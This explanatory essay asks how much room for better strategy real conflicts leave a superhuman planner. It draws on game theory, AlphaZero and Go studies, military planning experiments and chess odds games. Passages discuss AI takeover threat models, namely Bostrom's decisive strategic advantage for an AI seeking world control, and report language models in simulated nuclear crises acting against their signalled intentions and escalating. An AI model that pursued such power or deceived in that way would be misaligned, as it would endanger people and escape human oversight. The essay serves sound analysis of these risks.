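# How much room real conflicts leave for superhuman strategy

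## What strategic slack is and how it can be measured

Strategic slack is the gap between what a side in a contest achieves with its current strategy and what it could achieve with the best available strategy and the same resources. A competent tic-tac-toe player has none, because they can force a draw whether they move first or second, and no opponent, however intelligent, can beat them within the rules. In chess the gap is enormous, even after centuries of human study. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the engine Stockfish beats both Deep Blue and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years. The best human now has no realistic chance against an engine. Both sides start with the same sixteen pieces, so the engine's entire advantage comes from choosing better moves.

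How much power a superhuman planner would have depends partly on whether wars, cyber conflicts and political contests are more like tic-tac-toe or chess. A superhuman planner is a system that chooses strategies better than the best human individuals or teams in the domain. If war is like tic-tac-toe, an army with such a planner would gain little over an army with competent generals. If war is like chess, the planner could beat a force equal to its own, and perhaps a larger one, using strategies that staff colleges don't teach. Real conflicts differ from both games because the sides rarely start equal, the rules are loose, and the outcome depends a good deal on luck.

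### Slack against the present opponent and against the best reply

How much a side could gain depends on whether its opponent carries on as before or responds. Game theory has a measure for each case. Let v(a, b) be the average payoff to a side that plays strategy a while its opponent plays strategy b. Let a₀ be the strategy the side uses now, and b₀ the one its opponent uses now. Then:

> Slack against the present opponent = [max over a of v(a, b₀)] − v(a₀, b₀)

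> Slack against the best reply = [max over a of min over b of v(a, b)] − [min over b of v(a₀, b)]

"Max over a" means the highest payoff among all the strategies the side could adopt with its present resources. The strategy that earns the highest payoff against b₀ is the best response to b₀. "Min over b" means the payoff when the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the side. The second formula therefore compares the best result the side could guarantee with the result its current strategy guarantees.

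In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game, usually written v\*, is the most a side can guarantee itself against a perfect opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives the standard definition of exploitability as v\* minus a strategy's worst-case payoff. Slack against the best reply is therefore the exploitability of a₀.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how far apart the two measures can be. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, a player who chooses at random with equal chances averages 0. Always playing paper would raise the average to 0.1, because paper would beat rock in 40% of rounds and lose to scissors in 30%. The table lists the alternatives.

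| Player's strategy | Average against the 40/30/30 opponent | Average against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.1 | −1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | −1 |
| 40% paper, 30% rock, 30% scissors | +0.01 | −0.1 |

Slack is 0.1 a round against the current opponent. It falls to 0 against the best reply, because playing the three moves at random with equal probability already guarantees the value of the game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) confirms that this equal mixture is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing their own. Once the opponent plays the three moves equally often, paper no longer gains anything. If the opponent notices the switch to paper and answers with scissors, a player who stays with paper loses every round. Leaning only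 slightly towards paper reduces the risk and the gain in the same proportion.

A little algebra separates the sources of the gain. In a zero-sum game, slack against the present opponent equals

> [max over a of v(a, b₀) − v\*] + [v\* − v(a₀, b₀)]

The left bracket is the opponent's exploitability, and the right bracket is how far the side's present result falls short of the value of the game. In the example they are 0.1 and 0. An army may be able to do better because the enemy has an unexploited weakness or because the army's own methods are poor. The enemy can fix its weakness, but it cannot take back what the army gains by improving its own methods, since optimal play secures v\* against any opponent.

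### What people and programs leave unclaimed

Real players of rock-paper-scissors can be exploited, though less in the way the worked example assumed. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* reports that people overplay rock, and suggests that slightly favouring paper might help, but only for a short time. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes the bias towards rock as slight and notes that some studies did not find it.

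Better evidence comes from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), an analysis of 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A test for unequal use of the three moves flagged 36 of them (7.2%), barely more than the 25 or so that a test at the 5% level would flag by chance if everyone played perfectly at random. A test for dependence between one round and the next flagged 210. Most of those 210 used the three moves about equally often, so an opponent who only counted their moves would have found almost no slack, but one who studied the order could have found a good deal. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that beat people by predicting their next move from a fixed number of earlier ones.

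A poker experiment shows that a player can have no slack against the best reply but plenty against the actual opponent. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) used Leduc Hold'em, a two-player game with six cards, small enough for a computer to work out the equilibrium strategy almost exactly. It tested this strategy against twelve flawed opponents. The most reckless of them raised far too often, and a best response could have won about 1.26 big blinds a hand from it (the big blind is poker's usual unit for stakes). The equilibrium strategy, which was safe against every opponent, won only 0.018.

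Their own program tracked each opponent's habits and shifted from equilibrium play towards the best response. It won 0.839 a hand against the reckless opponent. Across all twelve opponents, it averaged 0.106 more than the equilibrium strategy, less than a quarter of what their average exploitability of about 0.46 would allow. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the milder opponents, and lost slightly against equilibrium play. Slack can therefore exist but be hard to exploit, because the player has to learn the opponent's habits during the game and loses by guessing wrong.

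### Measuring slack where nobody can calculate it

Exact figures like these exist only for small games, because finding a best response requires a computer to work through the whole tree of possible play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the practical limit near the simplest form of two-player Texas Hold'em, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. For larger games, the paper proposes freezing the program being tested and training an attacker to beat it. Whatever the attacker wins is a lower limit on the program's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

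Timbers and colleagues also object to exploitability as a measure for games such as chess. A strong player who can be beaten by one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because a perfect opponent wins every game against either. They suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This approach also suits real conflict fairly well, since every army presumably loses to some conceivable opponent with equal forces. The advantage of a superhuman planner depends on whether the winning plan is hard enough to find that human staffs miss it, but easy enough that the planner finds it in time.

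Nobody can write down v(a, b) for a war, or even list the strategies. In *Logical game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes "logical" chess, where the rules are treated as laws of nature and nothing exists beyond the board, from real-world chess, where a player can also bribe or drug the opponent or move the pieces when nobody is looking. The companion entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, when it is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies and its known workings set no firm bound on what somebody might achieve. It ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go. Tic-tac-toe therefore has zero slack only while players must keep to its rules.

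No rulebook limits the possible strategies in war and politics. Finding one better strategy therefore proves that there was slack, but a long search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there was none. An open-ended set of strategies doesn't by itself show that a planner would win, because opponents can step outside the rules too, and each new option for them can lower what a side can guarantee. A large gap also doesn't require so many options, as logical chess demonstrates.

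### The headroom argument

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, treats this as an open question about "headroom", her word for the room above human performance in a task. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that AI can vastly surpass people only at tasks with headroom, and that the amount varies by task.

She sees little room for improvement where people already know what the best performance looks like and come close to it, as in tic-tac-toe or solving a Rubik's cube. She also sees little where existing designs capture most of the value. Her example is the fork. A machine might improve forks faster than human designers, but it could not make one twice as good, because forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. Other tasks lack room because they are too complex. For example, small disturbances in the weather grow so quickly that AI probably cannot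 forecast it much further ahead than people can.

Grace expects plenty of room for improvement in tasks where speed is valuable and thinking time is the bottleneck, and in tasks that people do with clumsy mental methods, such as arithmetic. Before calculators existed, a careful observer could have predicted that machines would far outdo people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind. Room for improvement is also likely where theory indicates that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen. Perfect chess may be such a case, though Grace does not claim to know.

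She also lists competitive tasks among those with much room, since being slightly better than an opponent remains useful however good both become. But in a zero-sum contest, she adds, a machine may beat people consistently and still gain no more than people did, and if all sides invest in better play, none ends up better off. She imagines superb automated prosecutors facing superb automated defence lawyers, with verdicts much as before. This assumes that both sides have the machines. If only one side has them, it keeps the gain until the other catches up, and in a war that may be long enough to win.

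Most conflicts are only partly zero-sum, which also complicates the formulas. Two nuclear powers both prefer peace to mutual destruction, so "min over b" may assign the opponent a ruinous reply that it would never choose. Extra ability can even do harm in bargaining. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, points out that a negotiator may do better when unable to give up everything the other party wants. An additional option can lower the best available payoff when the opponent knows about it and presses for it, but never when the opponent's strategy is fixed.

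Grace guesses that the headroom in general is "a lot, but it isn't obvious". Her categories explain her uncertainty, since war is one of the competitive tasks that reward any edge but also has something in common with the weather.

### The two positions and the limits they dispute

Those who expect large slack often start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system seeking control of the world. One is "strategizing", the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* explains, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with such an ability might reach what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In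 the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) add that the size of the necessary lead depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The case for large slack is roughly that generals and ministers have probably missed more than chess players did. Chess players could replay and analyse their games for centuries and still missed much of what engines found, while generals and ministers get far fewer attempts in a domain with far more options. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they hold that the smartest party has many ways to win that no human imagined.

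Sceptics doubt that chess is the right guide. Armies, security services and political parties have long competed with everything at stake, and those that make gross errors tend to lose, so the easy improvements may already have been made. Further improvements may depend on forecasts that nobody can make. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, and separately Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, stress how chance and unpredictability limit long plans. The human side will also have computers, and it can copy or block a successful method. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, questions whether greater intelligence leads to power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine's relation to humanity with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain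 than a mouse but does not rule mice.

The dispute is about three limits: resources, adaptation and chance. Resources limit the strategies included in the maximum. A planner cannot fire shells that have not been made, and if every feasible plan ends in defeat, choosing the best one changes little. Adaptation moves the opponent away from b₀, as when the rock-paper-scissors player starts using the three moves equally often, and it can eliminate any part of the gain that came from the opponent's errors.

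Chance works differently, because v(a, b) is an average and a side experiences individual outcomes. The player who switches to paper against the 40/30/30 opponent has an advantage but still loses 30% of rounds, and has about a 10% chance of being behind after a hundred rounds. A poker player or a share trader can repeat the bet until results come close to the average, but a government fights few wars and may not survive one of them.

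## How machines search for strategies, from board games to military plans

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a machine can find better strategies than generations of experts did. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 after training partly on records of human games. In late 2017 its successor AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, overtook the best existing programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The method relies on features of games that real conflicts in war and politics may lack.

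### How AlphaZero finds a move

AlphaZero has a neural network, which judges a position at a glance, and a search procedure, which looks ahead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

> (p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position on the board, p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network alone gives only a first impression. To choose a move, the program uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

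1. From the current position it follows a line of play. At each turn it favours moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often.
2. When the line reaches a position the search has not examined, the network scores it.
3. That score feeds into the average value of every move along the line.
4. After many such lines, the program plays a move it has visited often, usually the one it has visited most.

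The search picks the opponent's moves in the same way, from the opponent's side. A trap that works only if the opponent overlooks it therefore scores badly once the search has found the way out. The program approximates the "max over a of min over b" in the definition of strategic slack without listing the strategies. The search is also selective, and in the 2017 tests AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

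The network learns through self-play, in which the program plays very many games against copies of itself. It starts with random settings and plays badly. After each game, training adjusts the settings θ to reduce the quantity

> l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the gap between the predicted result v and the actual result z. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p are close to π, the probabilities produced by the look-ahead search. The third discourages extreme settings.

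The second term lets the program improve without a teacher. Searching ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the network learns to guess at once what the search took thousands of steps to work out. The next search then starts from better guesses. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the same loop in terms of training data, where slightly better new games gradually replace the older ones.

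DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Board games provide everything this method needs. Their rules are exact, so the search never includes an impossible move or misses a legal one. A computer can simulate them quickly, which matters because chess training ran through about 2.9 billion positions. The program can return to any position and try something else, and it can lose millions of games without doing any harm. Every game also ends with an undisputed result.

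A war planner has none of these in full. The planner can build a simulator, but a search will exploit its errors. If the simulator overstates how often a missile hits, the search will favour plans that depend on the missile.

### What people had missed

The best-known discovery is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A year later a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that not one human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". The program that beat Ke still left much room for improvement, since within months it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

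Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program gave up chess pieces early, more readily than usual, for advantages that appeared many moves later. In shogi, it moved its king to the centre of the board, against established theory. Such moves seemed dangerous to the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu, yet AlphaZero kept control of the game.

In one chess position, a grandmaster missed an idea that AlphaZero found. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its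 original square.

The example comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attempt to extract such ideas from the network and teach them. The researchers compared the line AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines from the same search, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They kept only patterns that passed two tests. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve after training on positions that showed the pattern, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the pattern had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which eliminated 27.1% of those left.

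Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues fairly call this a proof of concept, since there was no comparison group, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Still, some of the best players in the world missed three quarters of these ideas at first and could learn some of them from a handful of examples.

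### How human play changed

Much larger-scale evidence comes from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and estimated how much the player's choice reduced the chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

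The average quality of moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the move in each game that first departed from all recorded sequences. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap almost disappeared.

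A player makes about thirty of the first sixty moves. If gains of six tenths of a percentage point per move simply add up, a player who had improved that much would finish the opening about 18 percentage points more likely to win against one who had not. Professionals had left that much room for improvement in a game they studied full-time, with prize money and national prestige at stake.

Memorising the machine's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before by that point. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the machine's line.

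A natural experiment makes it less likely that the before-and-after difference came from some other change in professional Go. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a study of Korean players in the army who had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Bilalić and colleagues also cite a finding that move quality levelled off less than two years after the first strong free program came out, at about two percentage points above its old level. Professionals thus learned what they could from the programs quite quickly.

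### Did the machines teach new principles?

The results in chess are less dramatic. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players between 1985 and 2021 and found mostly steady improvement. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when strong chess software and the internet reached ordinary homes. The neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero had no significant effect on the best players, at least by 2021, possibly in part because these players had already learned much of what they could from older engines.

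AlphaZero also confirmed a good deal of human theory. During self-play it discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings and played them often. For Go, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measures how much the mix of opening moves shifted between periods in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Players in the early twentieth century had changed the opening far more, without computers. Beheim concludes that humans and machines had converged, since programs trained without human games ended up close to existing practice.

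These findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues. Beheim mostly tracked the first two moves of the game, while Shin and colleagues scored the first sixty. Players had roughly the right broad plan but lost ground in carrying it out, often by following a sound rule in a position where it did not apply. The bishop detour fits this description. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, but they missed that the two belonged together in that position.

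How fast an opponent can copy an improvement depends on the kind of slack it exploits. If an army puts a new principle in a manual, its enemy can learn it by reading the manual. Better judgement in thousands of separate cases is harder to copy without a similar machine. Machine-found strategies have so far changed human practice mainly in games, which *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls a rare example of such change.

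### Large slack for humans, little for engines

Chess also shows that the room for better strategy can run out. Silver and colleagues note the common belief that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, which would give each side half a point.

Humans score far less against a chess engine than the 50% that perfect play would guarantee. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, at 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's peak at 2882. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 10 times as much as the opponent. The 818-point gap here predicts a ratio of more than 100 to 1, so Carlsen would score about 1%. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

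The gap between engines is much smaller. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Stockfish scored 42.6%, so it was at least 7.4 percentage points below the value of the game. Engines have improved a great deal since then, and organisers of top engine tournaments now start games from unbalanced positions because balanced ones produce too many draws. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a move, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw.

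High draw rates are strong evidence of near-perfect play but not proof, since two engines may misjudge the same positions. Stockfish can badly misjudge a "fortress", a locked position in which extra pieces are useless, even when a beginner can see that the game is a draw. Researchers have also beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions they misjudge. In chess, such weaknesses are too rare to give a human a realistic chance of winning.

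A superhuman planner could therefore have a crushing advantage over human staffs and almost none over another planner of the same kind, as with Grace's automated lawyers. Two near-perfect chess engines usually draw because they start with equal armies. In a war between unequal sides, the side that starts in the better position has the advantage if both play perfectly.

### Do the returns to more computing fade?

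The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever better machines. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that computing power had grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line. If designing intelligent machines works the same way, with the rate of progress proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. If strategy follows a similar pattern, a planner with a thousand times the computing power would be only modestly more skilled.

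The strength of the argument depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. Each extra 100 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by about 1.8. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, that ratio therefore grows exponentially against an opponent whose rating stays the same. Felten's chess data show that each further step takes far more computing than the last, but not that the steps stop mattering to the weaker player.

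Many planning problems become intractable as they grow, even for machines. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that a machine can still win because its human opponents face the same limit. A human Go player faces the same enormous tree of possible moves as AlphaGo, and neither can search all of it, so the player who searches it better wins.

Small advantages also accumulate. Branwen compares the chess engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Carlsen at 2882. Based on the rating gap, Komodo would be expected to score 94% of the points. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation ignores draws and treats the games as independent, but advantages still accumulate in any contest with many separate decisions. This applies less well to a war that depends on one or two decisions.

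Branwen adds that planners rarely need an exact solution. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a classic intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Intractability in theory therefore need not stop a planner in practice, but even a superhuman planner could shorten that tour by less than a twentieth of one per cent.

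### Games with hidden information

Unlike chess players, generals can't see all of their opponent's forces. When information is hidden, how good a move is depends on what the opponent infers from it. Bluffing by advancing a weak piece works only if the player sometimes advances a strong piece in the same way, so the player has to randomise between the two in the right proportions. A program training by self-play can then cycle through the same strategies, each beating the one before, as in rock-paper-scissors.

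For a long time, Stratego was the hardest test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Earlier industrial projects spent millions of dollars without surpassing the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that did surpass them and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

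Ataraxos, like AlphaZero, learns from self-play without human games. Its training changes the strategy a lot early on and less later, matching the size of the changes to a penalty that damps the circling. A separate network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program uses those predictions to draw several plausible arrangements, plays out its candidate moves against each, and shifts its strategy towards the moves that do best.

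Ataraxos, a Stratego program, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned extra money for each win or draw, while Ataraxos did not adapt. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship. Stratego therefore left a lot of room for play better than that of top humans.

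Generals.io, an online strategy game, adds time pressure. Two players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe a program they trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It won 74% of its games against one of the two strongest human players (189–67) and 64% against the other (32–18). This is a clear lead, but much smaller than that of chess engines, which are nearly certain to beat a human.

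Much of the achievement was in the simulator, which runs more than 40 million frames a second on one processor. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that the developers made the simulator 10,000 times faster and trained the program on 260 billion time steps.

Both games involve secrecy and bluffing, as war does, but the simulator covered everything that could happen in them. Both programs had exact rules for what each piece or army could do, and neither faced unreliable allies, broken supply lines or an enemy with an unfamiliar weapon. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

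### A fleet designed by machine

In an older case, from the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called EURISKO to design forces for a tournament based on *Traveller*, a science-fiction role-playing game. Each entrant designed a space fleet on a fixed budget under long, intricate rules. EURISKO generated designs, simulated battles between them, and revised both the fleets and its own rules of thumb for designing them. Lenat reviewed the results and discarded unpromising lines of search.

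The program settled on a fleet of 96 small, slow ships, while other entrants relied on far fewer, larger ones. It won the national championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but it won again in 1982 with a new design. When they said that a third win would end the tournament, Lenat stopped entering.

The victories are well known, but most of the detail comes from Lenat's own accounts, and nobody has repeated the work under controlled conditions. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. The story is therefore decent evidence that a human and a program working together found better strategies that experienced players had missed, but much weaker evidence of what the program could do by itself.

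The battles also took place entirely within the game's rules, and the swarm won because the designers had mispriced small ships. No rulebook sets the prices of real weapons, but armies can still misjudge what a weapon is worth, and an enemy may notice the mistake first.

### Planning air operations

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied the same methods to military planning in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They trained programs to plan attacks on air defences in a combat simulator that the US Defense Department uses. The programs learned to coordinate strike aircraft with jammers and decoys that distracted a missile battery.

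But the missions were highly simplified, and Zhang and colleagues could not say how much computing a realistic case would need, with dozens of aircraft against dozens of batteries. They also had little to check the simulator against. Air forces have flown few real missions of this kind, and nearly all succeeded, so there is little evidence about which plans would fail.

In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) make a similar point about warfare in general. Language models became good at writing code because examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check, whereas good data on combat are scarce. Self-play avoids part of this problem by generating its own data, but those data are only as good as the simulator, and Grossman and Goldman think nothing can replace battle as a test.

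The US Air Force compared machines with people more directly in 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software and human battle managers produced courses of action, the military term for alternative plans, for the same simulated problems. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said that in one case the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in about sixteen minutes. He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable.

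The Air Force later published better figures for quality. The best software's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. Human teams needed about nineteen minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard.

The speed advantage is large and credible. The quality advantage is harder to interpret, because the Air Force compared the best of several competing tools with human teams in general. The plans were also judged "viable" only on paper, since nobody flew the missions and no enemy responded to them. A plan can satisfy every constraint on fuel, range and weapons and still be the one the enemy expects. The experiments therefore show that software can produce acceptable plans much faster than people under pressure, but they did not test whether it finds winning plans that a good staff would miss given time.

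### Language models in simulated crises

Political strategy is even less like chess, because nobody can write down the rules or agree on how to keep score. Researchers have instead asked general-purpose language models to play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models sometimes acted against the intentions they had signalled, and they reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered.

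These games show that the models could reason about deception and credibility. They don't measure superhuman skill, because the models played each other and no human teams faced the same crises. The outcomes also depended on a scoring scheme that Payne devised, and the games had no voters, generals or allies who might refuse to go along. A model that escalated and "won" may have found a good strategy, or it may have exploited a scoring scheme that penalized simulated nuclear war too lightly. The simulation alone is not enough to tell which. Newer models have since replaced all three, but testing them in the same way would not resolve this uncertainty.

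### Search without an opponent

Mathematics shows what machine search can do when answers can be checked and no opponent resists. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

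Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that machines mostly find counterexamples, which take a lucky search more than a deep idea.

This counts against the argument that strong incentives will already have led people to find the easy improvements. Solving a famous problem brings lasting fame, and many able people had tried for decades. Yet a better searcher, once it existed, quickly found a great deal that they had missed.

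Mathematics is also close to ideal for the method. The rules are exact, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. A theorem does not change when somebody finds a way to prove it, whereas an army that learns of a plan against it can move its forces before the plan begins.

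## How much missing material better play can make up for

A chess engine beats a grandmaster from an equal position, but the sides in a war rarely start equal. In chess, the stronger player can give odds, which means starting without one or more pieces. Odds games between engines and people provide the clearest measurements of how much skill can make up for missing resources. The most useful figure is the break-even rating, the rating a human needs to score 50% against an engine that gives a stated handicap. A higher break-even rating means the engine's skill makes up for more.

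FIDE, the international chess federation, rates tournament players, while websites such as Lichess use their own rating scales, which run higher. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts an engine's performance in one set of fast games at 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale and 2860 on Lichess's. Ratings below are FIDE ratings unless the text names Lichess. International masters, one title below grandmaster, are typically rated around 2400, and the standard for a grandmaster is 2500.

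### The case that a queen is too much

In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders argued that AlphaZero was superhuman only when both sides started with the same pieces. Sanders put its rating at about 3500 and used grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. On these numbers, AlphaZero without its queen would play like someone rated about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. A 1,000-point Elo gap predicts that the grandmaster would score more than 300 game points for every 1 the engine scored.

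In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested how much missing material better play can make up for by playing Stockfish 14 at several handicaps. titotal's strength was about 1100, which gives a nominal chance of one in a million with equal material. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. With two extra bishops, the score was about even. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win.

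By the usual count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. But a rook starts in the corner and does little until the board opens up, so titotal was in effect playing the opening with equal forces. By the time the rook became useful, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

titotal also quotes Kaufman on how the value of a handicap depends on the players. Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even when giving a knight to students of about 1800, a difference of 600 points. An 1800 player can probably give a knight to a 1400, and a 1400 to an 1100. Between average eight-year-olds an extra knight may be worth only 50 points, because somebody will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. Extra material is worth most to people who know how to use it.

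titotal concluded that some imbalance will always be too great for any intelligence to overcome. That much is surely right, since a lone king cannot checkmate anybody. The experiment was a poor guide to where the limit lies, however. According to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, engines like Stockfish expect perfect replies and therefore pass up most of their attacking chances when they are behind. A program that expects human replies does far better.

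### Playing against a fallible opponent

AlphaZero's search assumes strong replies, which makes sense between evenly matched sides. But a side that starts a rook down will lose to perfect replies whatever it does, so its only hope is that its opponent makes mistakes. It does better to look for the best response to how people actually play than for the strategy with the best guaranteed result.

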